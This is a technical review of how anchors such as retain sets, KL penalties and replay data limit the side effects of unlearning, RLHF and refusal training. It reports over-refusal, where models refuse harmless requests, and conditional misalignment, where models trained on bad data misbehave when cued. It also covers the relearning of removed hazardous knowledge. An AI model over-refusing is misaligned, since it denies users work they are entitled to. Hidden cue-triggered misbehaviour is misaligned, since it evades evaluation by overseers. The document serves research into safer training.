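# How the choice of anchor distribution shapes the side effects of safety fine-tuning

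## What an anchor is and what it is meant to protect

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the context, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when developers adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts a very large body of text well. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen body of data. Developers use safety fine-tuning to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, bring its answers closer to what people prefer, or make it refuse harmful requests.

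A model's abilities share the same parameters, so an update meant for one behaviour usually shifts others. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, which Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* as a loss of performance on capabilities that the fine-tuning data do not represent. To limit the damage, developers add an anchor, which is a set of contexts paired with reference outputs that training keeps the model close to. The contexts might be encyclopaedia articles or harmless questions. The reference outputs might be the articles' own text, or the answers of the initial model (the model just before safety training). Scholz and colleagues use the word "anchor" for any reference signal that a method uses against forgetting, and they add that "the anchor bounds what a method can preserve".

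### Three kinds of safety fine-tuning

Unlearning is an attempt to delete selected knowledge from a trained model. The developer collects documents that contain the unwanted knowledge, called the forget set, and trains the model to predict them badly. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) set out to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks, and took their forget sets from papers in the medical database PubMed and material on the code-hosting site GitHub. The simplest method is gradient ascent, where each update makes the model less likely to produce the forget set's text. In *GRU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two goals of unlearning, which are to remove the unwanted knowledge and to retain the rest. Gradient ascent serves only the first, because its updates are so strong that they also damage the model's answers on unrelated topics.

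The usual remedy is a retain set, data on which the model trains to keep its old behaviour. Ideally it would contain all the training data outside the forget set, but *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) points out that storage, privacy and access often prevent this. Researchers therefore use a substitute. That paper uses a mixture of text close to the forget set's subject and general text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

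Two problems are common even with a retain set, and *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces both to the training objective. The prediction error on the forget set has no upper limit, so a model trained too long to raise it ends up producing nonsense. The retain set is also tiny compared with everything the model knows, so the rest is left unprotected. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, call the loss of unrelated knowledge over-forgetting. Under-forgetting is the reverse, where a supposedly deleted fact comes back when a user rephrases the question. Because nobody can list every fact that should survive, Peleg, Singh and colleagues conclude that the retain set "defines the effective forget set", meaning that the choice of examples to keep determines what the model forgets.

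Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards human preferences instead of particular facts. Most pipelines begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to predict those responses token by token. People then compare pairs of responses, and the developer uses their choices to train a separate reward model that can score any response. This training usually assumes that the chance of people preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores, as *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) sets out. In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to a set of prompts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty keeps the policy near a reference policy, usually the supervised fine-tuned model, as *From Approximation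 to Emergence* (2026) notes. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates human judgement, so an unconstrained policy can find text that scores well but reads badly. RLHF can also erode abilities that the model gained in pretraining. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) treat this erosion, commonly called the alignment tax, as a case of forgetting.

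Refusal training pairs harmful requests with refusals, mostly through supervised fine-tuning. Its characteristic side effect is over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an ordinary programming question with an alarming verb. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that harmful training requests also contain innocent wording, such as "Can you help me", which the model can learn to associate with refusal. Developers therefore add benign prompts with proper answers to the training data. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) builds this data by having the initial model answer instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, and calls the result a "utility anchor". In models that reason at length before answering, safety training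 can also reduce reasoning ability, a loss known as the safety tax.

### The common objective

Unlearning, RLHF and refusal training all fit one formula. Training looks for the parameters that minimise

total loss = safety loss + λ × average over the anchor of D(reference, trained model)

The safety loss is low when the model predicts the forget set badly, earns a high reward or refuses harmful requests, depending on what the safety training is for. D is some measure of distance between the reference outputs and those of the trained model, and λ (lambda) sets the weight of this distance relative to the safety loss. If λ is zero there is no anchor, and if it is very large the model hardly learns anything that would change its behaviour on the anchor.

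Authors write the formula in different ways. In unlearning, Wang and colleagues describe gradient ascent plus λ times a retain loss, with λ typically 1. Xue and colleagues weight the refusal examples by α and the benign examples by 1 − α, which is equivalent to λ = (1 − α)/α, so an α of 0.2 corresponds to a λ of 4. RLHF researchers usually maximise reward minus a penalty, which is the same formula with its sign reversed.

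The anchor term involves four decisions, and a developer can change each one independently. One is which contexts to measure the distance on. For a retain set, the developer fixes these contexts before training starts. In RLHF, they consist of the training prompts plus whatever the policy has generated so far in response, so they change as the policy changes.

The target outputs for an anchor can also come from different sources: people, the initial model, or another model. Only the initial model's outputs record the behaviour the anchor is meant to preserve, so training on text from elsewhere may teach the model something new.

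The distance between the trained model and the reference model can be measured in activations, token probabilities or parameters. Li and colleagues compare activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to its prediction, and penalise the squared difference between the trained and the frozen model at one layer. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) keeps the benign prompt-and-answer pairs of refusal training but uses them to measure how far the model's token probabilities have moved from a reference model's. Some of the methods that Lin and colleagues compare penalise movement of the parameters directly. A plain penalty on parameter movement involves no contexts. Elastic Weight Consolidation, a variant that Scholz and colleagues describe, does depend on contexts, because it weights the penalty on each parameter by an estimate of that parameter's importance, computed from a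 chosen set of data.

In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture on post-training, Lambert recounts that the first work to apply RLHF to language models used a controller to raise or lower the weight λ to reach a target distance. Small fixed weights later became normal. By 2026, many recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents had no penalty towards a reference model.

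### Forward KL, reverse KL and next-token loss

The commonest distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same set of words w, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) × ln [p(w) / q(w)]

The KL divergence between p and q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because it averages over the distribution that comes first. Forward KL puts the reference model first and averages over its outputs, while reverse KL puts the trained model first and averages over its outputs.

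Suppose that a sentence begins "If the program freezes," and that only three next words are possible. The reference gives "close" a probability of 0.5, "quit" 0.4 and "kill" 0.1. Safety training has made the model shy of violent verbs, and it now gives "close" 0.5, "quit" 0.49 and "kill" 0.01. Then

forward KL = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.49) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ 0 − 0.081 + 0.230 = 0.149

reverse KL = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.5) + 0.49 ln(0.49/0.4) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.1) ≈ 0 + 0.099 − 0.023 = 0.076

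When "kill" nearly disappears, forward KL is about twice as large as reverse KL. The gap widens if "kill" becomes even rarer and "quit" gains the lost probability. When the probability of "kill" is 0.001, forward KL is 0.372 and reverse KL is 0.106. As that probability approaches zero, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL levels off near 0.112 because it is an average over the trained model's own output, where "kill" no longer appears. If the two distributions are swapped, so that the trained model often uses a word that the reference rarely used, reverse KL is larger.

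*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), like other work in the literature, calls forward KL mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. Under forward KL, a model must keep some probability on everything the reference can produce. Under reverse KL, it can drop some of the reference's options for a modest penalty, but the penalty is large for output that is improbable under the reference. RLHF usually uses reverse KL because, as Lambert explains, trainers estimate the penalty on responses sampled from the policy. Forward versions also exist.

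Next-token loss is simpler and needs only text, not a reference model. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text. Pretraining minimises this loss, and supervised fine-tuning minimises it on the desired responses. Whether it works as a distance from the initial model depends on where the text came from.

If the reference generated the text, next-token loss and forward KL differ only by the reference's entropy, which does not depend on the trained model, so lowering one lowers the other by the same amount. In the example, "close", "quit" and "kill" appear with the reference's frequencies, and the trained model's average loss is −0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.4 ln 0.49 − 0.1 ln 0.01 ≈ 1.092. The reference's own loss on the same words, its entropy, is 0.943. The difference, 0.149, is the forward KL from before. *Forgetting in Language Models*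 (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the general derivation. It also cautions that next-token loss treats each sampled token as the single right answer, whereas KL uses the reference's whole set of probabilities, so the two move the parameters in the same direction on average, but next-token loss does so with more noise.

If the text came from another source, the equality still holds with that source in place of the reference. Next-token loss on this text therefore trains the model towards the habits of whoever wrote it, including habits the initial model never had. A KL penalty on the same text instead penalises any change from the initial model's predictions, whether or not those predictions matched the text.

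The table lists the usual forms of the main anchors. A replay buffer is a store of earlier or self-generated examples that developers mix into new training.

| Anchor | Contexts | Target outputs | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set (unlearning) | Harmless documents chosen in advance | The documents' own text, or the initial model's activations | Next-token loss, or squared difference of activations | λ, often 1 |
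| KL penalty (RLHF) | Training prompts and the policy's own responses | Reference policy's probabilities | Reverse KL | λ, often written β |
| Pretraining mix (RLHF) | Passages of pretraining text | The passages' own text | Next-token loss | A separate coefficient |
| Replay buffer | Earlier or self-generated text | That text, or a frozen model's probabilities | Next-token loss or forward KL | λ, or the share of replay in each batch |
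| Benign prompts (refusal training) | Harmless requests | Written answers, or the initial model's | Next-token loss or KL | 1 − α, or a separate coefficient |

### Side effects and their measurement

These distances don't measure harm. Marek and colleagues define forgetting as any change in a model's outputs on earlier data, and an anchor can restrain such changes. Users mostly care about changes that make the model worse, and an anchor that preserves the initial model's knowledge also preserves its mistakes. Researchers therefore test for side effects separately, by comparing the model before and after safety training.

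The standard test for lost knowledge is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. An overall score can hide losses close to the deleted material, so Peleg and colleagues wrote questions at varying distances from each topic to be forgotten. For the Challenger disaster of 1986, the closest questions are about the same space shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, and more distant ones are about the Columbia disaster and unrelated accidents. Some questions share only the form of the forgotten ones, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. A model that fails on these has learned to avoid a type of sentence. Others share only a word, such as the depth of Challenger Deep, the lowest known point of the ocean floor, and test whether the model has learned to avoid a name.

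Lost skill shows up in tasks the model has to carry out. Lin and colleagues use reading comprehension and translation alongside common-sense questions, and Scholz and colleagues include mathematics, coding and instruction following. The distinction between skill and knowledge is loose, since a comprehension test also draws on what the model knows.

Changed style covers fluency, tone, length and repetition, which multiple-choice scores do not measure. MT-Bench scores multi-turn conversations. Peleg and colleagues also measure the variety of a model's two- and three-word sequences to detect repetitive text, and have another language model compare answers from before and after unlearning. The judge model's biases affect its ratings, so a lower rating may reflect a difference in style more than a loss of quality.

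Tests of over-refusal use harmless prompts that look dangerous. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) cites XSTest and OR-Bench as the dedicated collections. The usual measure is the refusal rate, the share of such prompts that the model refuses. Xue and colleagues count refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", a simple method that can miss polite evasions worded differently.

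## Why a penalty protects only the contexts where it is applied

An anchor term measures distance on a limited set of contexts, but training changes parameters that the model uses in every context. Whether a penalty on encyclopaedia articles preserves arithmetic depends on how much the same parameter changes affect both. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) gives a short calculation that makes this precise for small changes under forward KL, and reports an experiment that applied the same penalty to different sets of contexts.

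### The penalty near the initial model

Before a language model outputs probabilities, it computes a score for every token, called a logit. It then exponentiates the logits and divides by their total to get probabilities. Take a single context, and let q₀ be the reference's next-token distribution and q the trained model's. The gradient of forward KL with respect to the trained model's logits is q − q₀. If the reference is the initial model, q and q₀ are equal when training starts, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero. The first term that matters is therefore quadratic. When the logits change by a small vector u,

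forward KL ≈ ½ uᵀKu, where K = diag(q₀) − q₀q₀ᵀ

K is the covariance matrix of the reference's next-token distribution, so uᵀKu is the variance of the logit change u when tokens are drawn from that distribution. Raising every logit by the same amount has zero variance and adds no penalty, because the probabilities don't change.

In the earlier example, the reference gave "close" a probability of 0.5, "quit" 0.4 and "kill" 0.1. Lowering the logit of "kill" by 0.1 adds a penalty of about ½ × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.00045. The exact forward KL is 0.00044 and the exact reverse KL is 0.00043, so the choice between them hardly matters for small changes. It mattered in the earlier example because the probability of "kill" had fallen tenfold. The same change to the logit of "close" adds a penalty of 0.00125, nearly three times as much, because the reference gives that word a higher probability.

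Training adjusts parameters, and the logits follow. The Jacobian J is a table of how much each logit changes per unit change in each parameter, so a small parameter change δ changes the logits by about Jδ. Substituting this for u and averaging over the anchor gives

penalty ≈ ½ δᵀHδ, where H = average over anchor contexts of JᵀKJ

H is the curvature of the penalty, and for small parameter changes it captures the anchor's entire effect. If a change leaves the output probabilities the same in every anchor context, its penalty is zero to second order, however much it alters the output elsewhere. Increasing the weight λ multiplies H, which raises the penalty on directions that already have one but adds none to the rest. Only different anchor contexts can change which directions are unpenalized.

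Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, obtain the same kind of quadratic form for reverse KL. They point out that even a penalized direction can cause problems, because where the curvature is small, the parameters can move far while adding little to the penalty. The quadratic approximation holds only near the initial model, and a direction that is flat at first may be penalized more heavily further away.

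Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use the free directions deliberately in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. They run general-task data through the initial model and record the vectors that enter each weight matrix W. If X is the matrix of those vectors, any update Δ with ΔX = 0 leaves the output WX unchanged. They project each safety gradient onto updates of this kind. They drop the KL penalty because it pulls the model back towards an unsafe reference. They also prove that the projected gradient still improves the safety objective for a small enough step.

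Niu and colleagues describe this as a guarantee that general capabilities survive, but the proof covers only the inputs recorded in X. Even for those inputs, the guarantee is approximate in practice, because few directions have exactly zero effect and the method treats eigenvalues of XXᵀ below 0.0005 as zero. They report almost no loss on seven general benchmarks, which suggests that their data represented those tasks well. The guarantee would not protect a task that relied on directions missing from X.

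### An invented example with two parameters

The following numbers are invented. A model has two parameters, x and y, both zero at the start. Ability A depends only on x and ability B only on y, each with curvature 4, so their drifts, meaning the KL divergence on each ability's own contexts, are 2x² and 2y². The safety loss is x + y. Its gradient is (1, 1), so lowering either parameter makes the model equally safer. A ridge penalty of ½(x² + y²) stands in for the limits that a small learning rate and a short training run put on movement. With an anchor on ability A alone,

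total loss = x + y + ½(x² + y²) + λ × 2x²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives x = −1/(1 + 4λ) and y = −1. When λ is 1, the parameters move by (−0.2, −1). Ability A drifts by 0.08 and ability B by 2.0, which is as far as B would drift with no anchor.

If half of the anchor contexts exercise A and half exercise B, the average drift is x² + y², and both parameters move to −1/(1 + 2λ). To compare this mixture fairly with the first anchor, λ is set to 1/3, so that both lower the safety loss by 1.2. Both parameters then move to −0.6, and each ability drifts by 0.72.

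| Anchor | λ | Change in (x, y) | Fall in safety loss | Drift in A | Drift in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (−1, −1) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| A only | 1 | (−0.2, −1) | 1.20 | 0.08 | 2.00 |
| A only | 10 | (−0.024, −1) | 1.02 | 0.001 | 2.00 |
| Even mixture | 1/3 | (−0.6, −0.6) | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Even mixture | 1 | (−0.33, −0.33) | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

At equal safety progress, the mixture reduces total drift from 2.08 to 1.44, but ability A drifts nine times as far as it did with an A-only anchor. A developer who cares mainly about A would prefer the A-only anchor. Raising λ to 10 with that anchor does not protect B and reduces the safety gain.

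Real abilities share parameters, so anchoring one can also protect others. Suppose a third ability drifts by 2(0.6x + 0.8y)². Its drift is 3.92 with no anchor and 1.69 with the anchor on A alone (λ = 1), although the anchor includes none of its contexts. Anchoring one ability can also increase another's drift. If the third ability instead drifts by 2(0.6x − 0.8y)², the two parameter changes nearly cancel without an anchor, and the drift is only 0.08. Anchoring A limits the change in x while y still changes, which raises the drift to 0.92. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how far a real anchor's protection extends.

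### Moving one penalty between contexts

Shi and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, with no safety objective, to teach new facts to three small instruction-tuned models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. One set of facts came from technical documents on energy and engineering, and the other from biomedical articles that went online after the models' release. In each of the six combinations of model and fact set, the model trained for 300 steps on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs and then answered 512 reworded questions about the same facts.

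Shi and colleagues measured acquisition and forgetting. Acquisition is the increase in the percentage of these questions for which at least two of three judge models marked the answer as containing the core facts. Forgetting is the average drop in score on subsets of five benchmarks, with any improvement counted as zero. The benchmarks were IFEval (following instructions, as checked by a program), MATH-500, BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks), HumanEval+ (programming) and MMLU.

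Without an anchor, average forgetting was 28.1 points. Scores on the four benchmarks that require a written answer fell by 35 points on average, while MMLU, which is scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, fell by only 0.4. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and the models became terse everywhere. The median reply to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. When a prompt asked for a lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, SmolLM3 wrote a single sentence that began with a capital letter.

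The pass rate fell by 11 points on instructions about length, but by about 55 points or more on instructions about format or about how a reply should begin or end, so brevity alone does not explain the failures. The models had changed how they behaved as assistants, but this barely affected their results on a test based on option probabilities.

Shi and colleagues then added a forward-KL penalty towards the initial model, with λ = 0.25, and applied it to three kinds of text. The first was the new factual answers. The second was text that the initial model generated from only a start-of-text marker, outside the chat format, which is how Marek and colleagues sample their replay data. The third was the initial model's answers to 9,600 general instructions, split equally among instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation. Each model answered every instruction once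 before training, in at most 512 tokens.

Two further controls kept the instructions but changed the targets. The first replaced the reference's full probabilities with the tokens of the saved answers, trained with next-token loss. The second used the same loss on the answers that came with the instruction collection. The table gives averages over the six combinations, with length relative to the initial model's.

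| Anchor contexts and answers | Target | Change on IFEval | Length of IFEval replies | Forgetting | Acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −44.9 | 0.11 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| New factual answers | Full probabilities | −43.3 | 0.19 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Unprompted samples | Full probabilities | −14.2 | 0.62 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| General instructions, collection's answers | Tokens | −7.4 | 0.74 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
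| General instructions, model's own answers | Tokens | −4.0 | 0.82 | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| General instructions, model's own answers | Full probabilities | −2.6 | 0.85 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

Acquisition stays between 14.0 and 15.7 points across the anchors, so the models that forgot less did not do so by learning less. The weakest result, 20.6, came from anchoring on factual answers, and some of the gap may reflect the amount of anchor data. Factual answers are short, and the penalty on them covered about a tenth as many token positions as the penalty on instruction answers. The factual training is also meant to change the model's behavior in these contexts, so the two losses directly conflict there.

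The comparison with unprompted samples is cleaner because Shi and colleagues matched the number of tokens in each sequence. Instruction answers gave less forgetting in all six combinations, but the size of the advantage depended on the model. On biomedical facts, forgetting in SmolLM3 was 5.3 points with unprompted samples and 4.3 with instruction answers, while in Phi-4-mini it was 14.0 and 1.4. Unprompted text evidently uses some of the same parameters as chat replies, with more overlap in some models than in others.

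Forgetting also depended on the source of the answers. With the same instructions and loss, it was 7.5 points with the collection's answers and 3.1 with the model's own. The collection's answers harmed SmolLM3 most, lowering its MMLU score by 18.2 points in one domain and 12.3 in the other. About half of the collection's academic answers opened with an empty reasoning block, and SmolLM3 learned to produce one. Removing the block from the data stopped this but did not restore the MMLU score, so the cause of most of that loss is unknown. SmolLM3 accounts for only part of the difference between the two sources. Over the four combinations with the other two models, average forgetting was 5.8 points with the collection's answers and 2.4 with the model's own.

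Full probabilities did only slightly better than sampled tokens, at 2.4 points against 3.1. The corrected confidence interval for the overall score (acquisition minus forgetting) included a tie in all six combinations. Similar results are expected from two targets that differ only in noise. At the start of training, full probabilities don't push the model in any direction, while each sampled token still pushes it towards predicting that token.

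Shi and colleagues also tried heavier weights on the engineering facts with two of the models. Raising λ from 0.25 to 4 increased forgetting from 4.7 to 5.1 points in SmolLM3 and reduced it from 1.4 to 1.2 in Qwen3, which also lost a quarter of its acquisition. Changing the anchor's contexts had helped more than this sixteenfold increase in weight. At the original weight, moving from unprompted samples to instruction answers reduced forgetting from 7.5 to 4.7 points in SmolLM3 and from 11.0 to 1.4 in Qwen3.

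The figure of 2.4 applies to abilities that the anchor covered, because the benchmarks resemble its instructions. Shi and colleagues note that they did not test abilities absent from the replay data, such as safety behaviour and long-context use. All three models are also small, with three to four billion parameters. The experiment is good evidence that where a penalty is applied matters, but its numbers may not hold for refusal training or unlearning, where the training loss changes different behaviour.

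### A bound in one prompt format

A developer might hope that a small enough KL divergence guarantees safe behaviour whatever the anchor. A theorem does connect the two. Suppose a judge scores every response from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe, so that the average score is the unsafe rate. Pinsker's inequality then gives

change in unsafe rate ≤ √(KL/2)

Here KL is the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses, averaged over prompts. With a KL of 0.02, the unsafe rate can change by at most ten percentage points. The inequality holds for each prompt, and it also holds for the prompts as a group because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.

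Both sides of the inequality must refer to the same prompts in the same format. This condition was not met when Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a prompt and favours those scoring above the group's average. During training, a system message told the model to refuse harmful requests. They removed it for testing because people who download an open model may not use a system message. The KL penalty therefore constrained behaviour with the message present. As they note, it does not bound the unsafe rate in plain chat, where the divergence could be much larger.

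Even for the training format, a small logged KL doesn't rule out a large change in the model's responses. In this run, the logged KL stayed below an average of about 0.0019 per token, and the responses were about 750 to 800 tokens long. The divergence of a whole response is the sum over its tokens, which could be about 1.5, and the inequality then allows a change of roughly 85 percentage points. Using the per-token average instead would wrongly suggest a change of at most three points. The logged value is also only a rough guide to the true divergence, because the sampling settings altered the probabilities from which the model drew its tokens.

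In plain chat, the unsafe rate was 15.4% before GRPO and 15.2% after it, so the training had no detectable benefit there. On a test of 200 mathematics problems, correct answers fell from 186 to 176. On most of the newly failed problems, the model gave no final answer, which suggests that it was not finishing its responses. This is weak evidence of a side effect, because the p-value is 0.052 and there was only one training run, but it shows that a low logged KL is compatible with a noticeable fall in accuracy elsewhere.

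Anchoring the parameters themselves is one way to avoid dependence on format. Latif and colleagues did this in a second method, which tries random changes to the model, moves towards those that earn a higher safety reward, and pulls the parameters back towards their starting values. The pull is the same in every direction, like the ridge in the invented example, so it doesn't depend on prompts or their format. The plain-chat unsafe rate fell to 9.9% with the pull, compared with 13.8% without it. The two versions solved 185 and 183 of the mathematics problems.

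These results favour the parameter anchor, although they too come from one training run each. A parameter anchor also resists useful changes as strongly as harmful ones. Limiting parameter movement does not guarantee a known limit on behavioural change unless one knows how sensitive behaviour is to the parameters, which Latif and colleagues did not measure.

Smaller differences between prompts than a missing system message can also matter. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, begins to misbehave in unrelated conversations. One proposed remedy is to add benign data. The experiments mixed benign and bad data in a single training set, with either similar or quite different formats, and also tried training on the benign data after the bad data. The resulting models could behave well in standard evaluations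 and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the bad data. The benign examples had corrected behavior only in contexts that resembled them. This is an extreme case, since safety training does not normally include deliberately bad data, but it shows how an evaluation that resembles the anchor can miss damage elsewhere.

### Averages and rare failures

The penalty can also miss damage within the anchor, because it is an average. Even an average over a few benchmarks can obscure a large loss on one of them. When SmolLM3 learned the engineering facts with the best anchor that Shi and colleagues tested, its average forgetting was 4.7 points, but it lost 10.9 points on HumanEval+.

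In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) use a simple construction to prove that a limit on average damage can allow unacceptable damage on some prompts. Suppose that damage above 1 on some scale is unacceptable and that a developer limits the average to 0.05. A model with damage of 1.2 on 4% of prompts and none on the rest has an average of 0.048, so it satisfies the limit despite failing on those 4%.

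If damage cannot be negative, its average partly limits how common such failures can be. By Markov's inequality, the share of prompts with damage above a threshold is at most the average divided by that threshold, here 5%. KL divergence is never negative, so the same bound applies to a KL penalty. If the average KL over an anchor of 10,000 contexts is 0.01, at most 200 of them can have a KL above 0.5. Whether 200 is acceptable depends on which contexts they are.

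The change in next-token loss gives no such assurance, because it can be negative. If 90 examples improve by 0.1 each and 10 worsen by 0.9 each, the average change is zero. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit the share of examples whose loss rises by more than a threshold τ above the reference's, requiring that share to be at most α. A count of failures has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a function that is never smaller:

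average over examples of max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0) ≤ α

Δ is the increase in an example's loss, and β controls how steeply the function increases. At each step, the method keeps the ordinary training gradient if it satisfies the constraint. Otherwise, it changes the gradient only as much as needed to satisfy the constraint.

One experiment tested this on the reverse of safety fine-tuning, where the aim is to preserve safe behaviour while a model learns another task. Three models were trained on 5,000 safe responses, and each was then fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, half of which were harmful in the main comparison.

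On grade-school mathematics with Qwen-3.5-4B, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 17.0% to 63.3%, but it also raised the share of harmful responses from 35.0% to 63.7%. With the constraint, the share of harmful responses stayed near its starting level, at 36.0%, but accuracy reached only 26.7%. SafeGrad, a competing method that removes conflicts between the task gradient and a KL-based safety gradient, reached 54.2% accuracy with 49.5% harmful responses.

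It is less clear that emphasizing rare failures produced this result. The main experiments set τ to 0.1, β to 10 and α to 0.05. With those values, the function simplifies to 10 × max(Δ, 0), so the constraint limits the average rise in loss to 0.005, counting improvements as zero. This limit is strict, but it gives no extra weight to the worst cases. The severe end of the distribution also worsened on Qwen-3.5-9B. The share of harmful responses stayed close to its starting value of 54.6% on all three tasks, but the 90th percentile of the judge's harm probability rose from 0.78 to between 0.82 and 0.86.

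## Retain sets in unlearning: general text or text close to what is removed

Developers who want a model to forget how to make a virus more dangerous usually want it to keep ordinary virology, which is also the knowledge most likely to be damaged. Researchers working on hazardous knowledge have often used general encyclopaedia articles as the retain set, although virology papers would seem the obvious choice. They are following Li and colleagues, who did so when they released the WMDP benchmark and an accompanying unlearning method.

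### How activation-based unlearning works

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry whose answers are close to dangerous knowledge but add little danger themselves. Each question has four options, so unlearning should bring accuracy down to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Li and colleagues train on documents about the hazardous subjects and never on the questions, because they want to remove a whole area of knowledge using limited samples. They left chemistry out of the unlearning experiments because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the harm to general ability.

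Their method changes activations, which form one vector per token at each of the layers that a text passes through. It picks one early layer and a random direction u, then trains the model to send every token of hazardous text to the same distant point cu, where c is a fixed number. For harmless text, it keeps each token's vector where a frozen copy of the initial model puts it:

total loss = average over forget set of ‖h − cu‖² + α × average over retain set of ‖h − h₀‖²

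Here h is a token's activation in the trained model, h₀ is its activation in the frozen copy, and α has the same role as λ in the general formula. Each update changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. Training alternates between subjects when there are two to remove.

The later layers are unchanged, but they now receive nearly the same vector for every token of a hazardous text. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows that if each activation equals cu plus a little random noise, then to a first approximation the logits equal a fixed vector plus noise, whatever the text was about. The model therefore tends to answer with nonsense rather than a refusal. Dang and colleagues also found that a fixed c works poorly in the middle and later layers, where normal activations can be longer than c. Their variant,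 Adaptive RMU, sets c in proportion to the length of the original activation.

### Why Li and colleagues chose WikiText

Li and colleagues built retain sets close to the hazardous subjects. For biology, they sampled PubMed papers from across the field, excluding those in the forget set and any that matched a list of hazardous keywords. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for ordinary computing topics such as databases, operating systems and web development. They ended up using WikiText instead of either set. They write that the method performed better in practice when the retain set differed clearly in content from the forget set, "so as not to relearn the unlearned knowledge".

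Relearning needs some explanation here, because the retain loss does not train the model to predict the retain text. It pulls activations back towards those of the initial model, which still had the hazardous knowledge. A short calculation shows how this can cancel the forgetting. Suppose that a token appears in a hazardous paper and in a harmless one, in such similar surroundings that the model gives it the same activation in both. If the two cases are equally common, the loss for this token is lowest at

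h = (cu + αh₀) / (1 + α)

The activation moves only 1/(1 + α) of the way from its old position to the new one. An early version of the method set α to 7 for Yi-34B and 5,000 for Zephyr-7B. The activation would move an eighth of the way in Yi and about 0.02% in Zephyr, so the model would forget almost nothing. Real models often represent the two papers differently, so some forgetting is possible, but less as the texts become more alike.

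WikiText rarely causes this conflict, but few of its articles resemble an introductory virology text. The retain loss therefore does little to stop the model's activations on such a text from shifting along with its activations on the hazardous papers. The forgetting may then spread to neighbouring subjects, whereas a retain set closer to the removed text risks undoing the forgetting.

One experiment might have tested relearning directly. Li and colleagues unlearned cybersecurity in Mistral-7B, Zephyr's base model, then fine-tuned it on more cybersecurity text, and its WMDP-Cyber score recovered. That text was the retain set according to the body of the paper, but the forget set according to the figure's caption. If it was the retain set, harmless programming material was enough to bring back the hazardous knowledge, which would strongly support their choice. Otherwise, they simply taught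 the model the removed material again.

### What WikiText failed to protect

The numbers in the WMDP paper differ between versions. In an earlier version, Li and colleagues call the method CUT, take its direction u from keywords such as "malware analysis", and use 4,157 questions. In the published version, they call it RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), draw u at random, and use 3,668 questions. The table gives Zephyr-7B's scores before and after unlearning both subjects, as percentages except for MT-Bench.

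| Test | Before CUT | After CUT | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 65.5 | 29.3 | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| WMDP-Cyber | 42.9 | 24.9 | 44.0 | 28.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| MMLU, college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | – | – |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | – | – |
| MMLU, college computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | – | – |
| MMLU, computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | – | – |
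| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.33 | 7.10 |

CUT reduced the virology score to the level of guessing but lowered the college biology score by less than a point. The RMU version plots the scores for individual subjects and describes the same pattern. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if each counted equally, the drops in virology and computer security would together lower the overall score by only 0.75 points.

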